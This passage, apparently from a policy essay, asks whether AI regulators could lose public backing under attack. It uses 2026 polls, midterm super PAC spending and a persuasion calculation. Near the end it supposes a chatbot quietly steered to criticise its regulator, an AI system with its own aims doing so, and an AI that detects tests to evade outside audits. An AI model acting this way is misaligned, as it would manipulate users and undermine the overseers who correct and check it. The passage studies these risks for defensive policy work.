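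An unfamiliar institution can be easier to attack, since people's opinions of it are easier to change. But much of the anger at courts comes from people who lost something they cared about, as many Democrats did in *Dobbs*. A new regulator has not yet disappointed anyone, so an attacker would find it harder to stir up resentment against it. The GPT-4o users show how quickly resentment can form once a decision affects people personally.

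Democrats and Republicans disagree much less about AI than about the Supreme Court. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. But the parties already differ more on other questions. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Trump has described warnings about AI as a "hoax". If he attacked a particular regulator in the same terms, the experiments on courts suggest that his admirers would become more hostile to it and his opponents more supportive.

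### Can messages lower that backing?

An attack on AI oversight is already under way, though it targets a proposal rather than an existing body. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually describes a regulator that serves the companies it is supposed to control, but Sacks meant that large companies were asking for rules that small competitors could not afford. He argued that audits and evaluations were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

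The argument about costs is ordinary criticism of a policy, and a reasonable reply is that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download them and remove their safeguards. The charge of capture goes further because it implies that Amodei's talk of safety hides a commercial motive. It resembles the claim that justices are "politicians in robes", which did the most damage when it came from law professors.

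Some on the left are also suspicious of the companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. People may find a charge more believable when critics on both sides make it than when only a presidential adviser does. But Noah wants regulation, so readers who accept the charge from him may conclude that overseers should be more independent of the companies. The same accusation could therefore defeat Amodei's plan and increase support for a stricter one. Nobody appears to have measured how the accusation affected public opinion.

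Any attacker would have to overcome a public that is already worried about AI. The table gives results from four surveys in 2026:

| Survey | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned than excited: 52% | More excited than concerned: 9% |
| Quinnipiac, September | More harm than good in daily life: 53% | More good than harm: 34% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Bad for society: 57% | Good for society: 42% |
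| AP-NORC, October | Developing too fast: 64% | – |

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), the source of the Pew figures, compares five surveys with random samples and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. The wording still affected the results. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 percent chose, and this partly explains why so few people were mainly excited. The ratio of concerned to excited Americans in Pew's surveys also rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. The AP-NORC figure comes from *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026).

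Support for rules is even more one-sided. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

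These polls are the strongest evidence against the idea that messages could easily turn Americans against oversight. But they don't measure diffuse support for overseers. People can want safety standards and still distrust the officials who would write them, just as most Poles endorsed independent courts while losing confidence in their own. Someone who fears AI might even blame regulators for failing to control it.

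Respondents were also approving a principle with little to lose personally, as in polls about obeying court rulings. People would find it harder to support a rule that took away their favourite AI assistant. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 50 percent said AI was good for them personally, eight points more than the share who thought it was good for society. An attacker could use that difference by telling users what they would lose under a restriction rather than making general arguments about AI.

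### Would people believe an AI system?

Many people consult the same assistant every day about their health, work or families, and some may come to see it as a knowledgeable friend with no political interests. Its criticism of a regulator might sound to them more like the law professors' criticism of the Supreme Court than like Trump's.

An AI's maker would be less convincing. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that these leaders are becoming "a monumental political liability" in Washington. Companies that openly attacked a regulator would probably gain little, and might persuade some people that the regulator was doing its job.

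People might apply the same suspicion to a company's chatbot if they noticed it criticising the company's regulator. But distrust of an executive doesn't always extend to the product, and people who dislike AI still use it. In the ABC News poll, 62 percent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Many Americans apparently expect others to rely on AI however much they worry about it.

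### An illustration of how far opinion might move

A simple calculation can combine what researchers know about persuasion with guesses about how many people an attacker could reach:

shift in average opinion = share of people reached × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. In the low case, a campaign reaches 1 percent of adults with passing remarks. Each remark moves opinion by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. After most of a year, 14 percent of the effect remains, as in the longest follow-up so far.

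The high case assumes that half of all adults, roughly the share of Americans who use chatbots, have a full conversation in which the chatbot argues against an overseer. It also assumes that each conversation moves opinion by 12 points and that 40 percent of the effect remains after a month.

- Low case: 0.01 × 2 × 0.14 = 0.0028 points
- High case: 0.50 × 12 × 0.40 = 2.4 points

The high figure is more than 800 times the low one. Raising one input at a time shows where most of that difference comes from:

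| Input | Low value | High value | Shift if only this input rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people reached | 1% | 50% | 0.14 points |
| Effect per person | 2 points | 12 points | 0.017 points |
| Share that lasts | 14% | 40% | 0.008 points |

Reach matters most because it is the least certain input, even though doubling any input would double the result. Researchers have measured the effect of a conversation many times, but nobody knows how many people would have one about AI regulators. Campaigns struggle to start political conversations, and users seldom start them either.

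Even the high case is a modest shift of 0.024 on the 0-to-1 scale that researchers use for courts, about a third of the drop in Democrats' support around the *Dobbs* ruling. On the generous assumption that each 0.01 means one adult in a hundred changes sides, support for independent safety standards would fall from 86 to about 84 percent.

The calculation could still understate the danger in some circumstances. The high case would give a shift of 6 points before any of the effect faded, which could matter if a legislature voted immediately after the conversations. An attacker could also target the voters of a few undecided legislators, so a small national average could hide a larger local shift. Repeated conversations might have a larger or longer-lasting effect than one. But the calculation also leaves out all replies from the other side, which could reduce the effect.

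Of the three attackers, the company that runs a popular assistant has the best chance of reaching many people, because it could change the answers that everyone gets. It would still have to wait for users to ask about regulation or make the assistant raise the subject unprompted, which people might notice. An AI system with its own aims would have the same reach if every copy shared those aims. A politician would have to persuade strangers to talk to a chatbot, so would probably stay close to the low case.

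### Can defenders keep up?

The 2026 midterm elections tested how much the AI industry's money could hurt politicians who favoured regulation. Two networks worked through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not coordinate with candidates. Before the elections, Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that groups backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's investment firm wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed them.

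Their main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and was running for Congress. In the Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but shortly before election day only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's network did spend $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, and on the same day voters rejected data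 centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

These results suggest that the industry can't easily buy public support, but they are weak evidence about attacks on overseers. Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, so it may have been a bad year for Republicans. The money also funded campaigns for and against candidates, not chatbot conversations about regulators. And a campaign against one legislator could frighten other legislators even if it didn't change anyone's opinion of AI, much as threats can intimidate judges without changing public opinion.

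The race in New York shows that supporters of regulation can raise as much money as its opponents, or more. They can also use the same AI tools, so an attacker would not keep a technical advantage for long. By the end of November, several of the most powerful people in the industry, including Amodei, were also arguing for limits. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted companies to prove their safeguards before building much more capable systems, even though Brockman was also a major donor to Leading the Future. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

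Overseers can answer critics more freely than judges can. A regulator can publish evidence, give interviews and relax a rule that proves too strict. Company evaluators have less freedom, because they may have to keep their findings confidential and their employer may be the one under attack. Overseers' own remarks can also do them harm. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon", and the post became part of the users' case against the company.

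Attacks that defenders could not see would be the hardest to counter. A regulator can reply within hours to a politician's speech or a television advertisement because both are public, but a chatbot's remarks about the regulator would be spread over millions of private conversations. Outsiders who regularly checked the major assistants' answers would probably catch a company that had changed its chatbot for everyone. These checks would work less well against a company that changed the answers only for certain users, or against an AI system that could detect tests.
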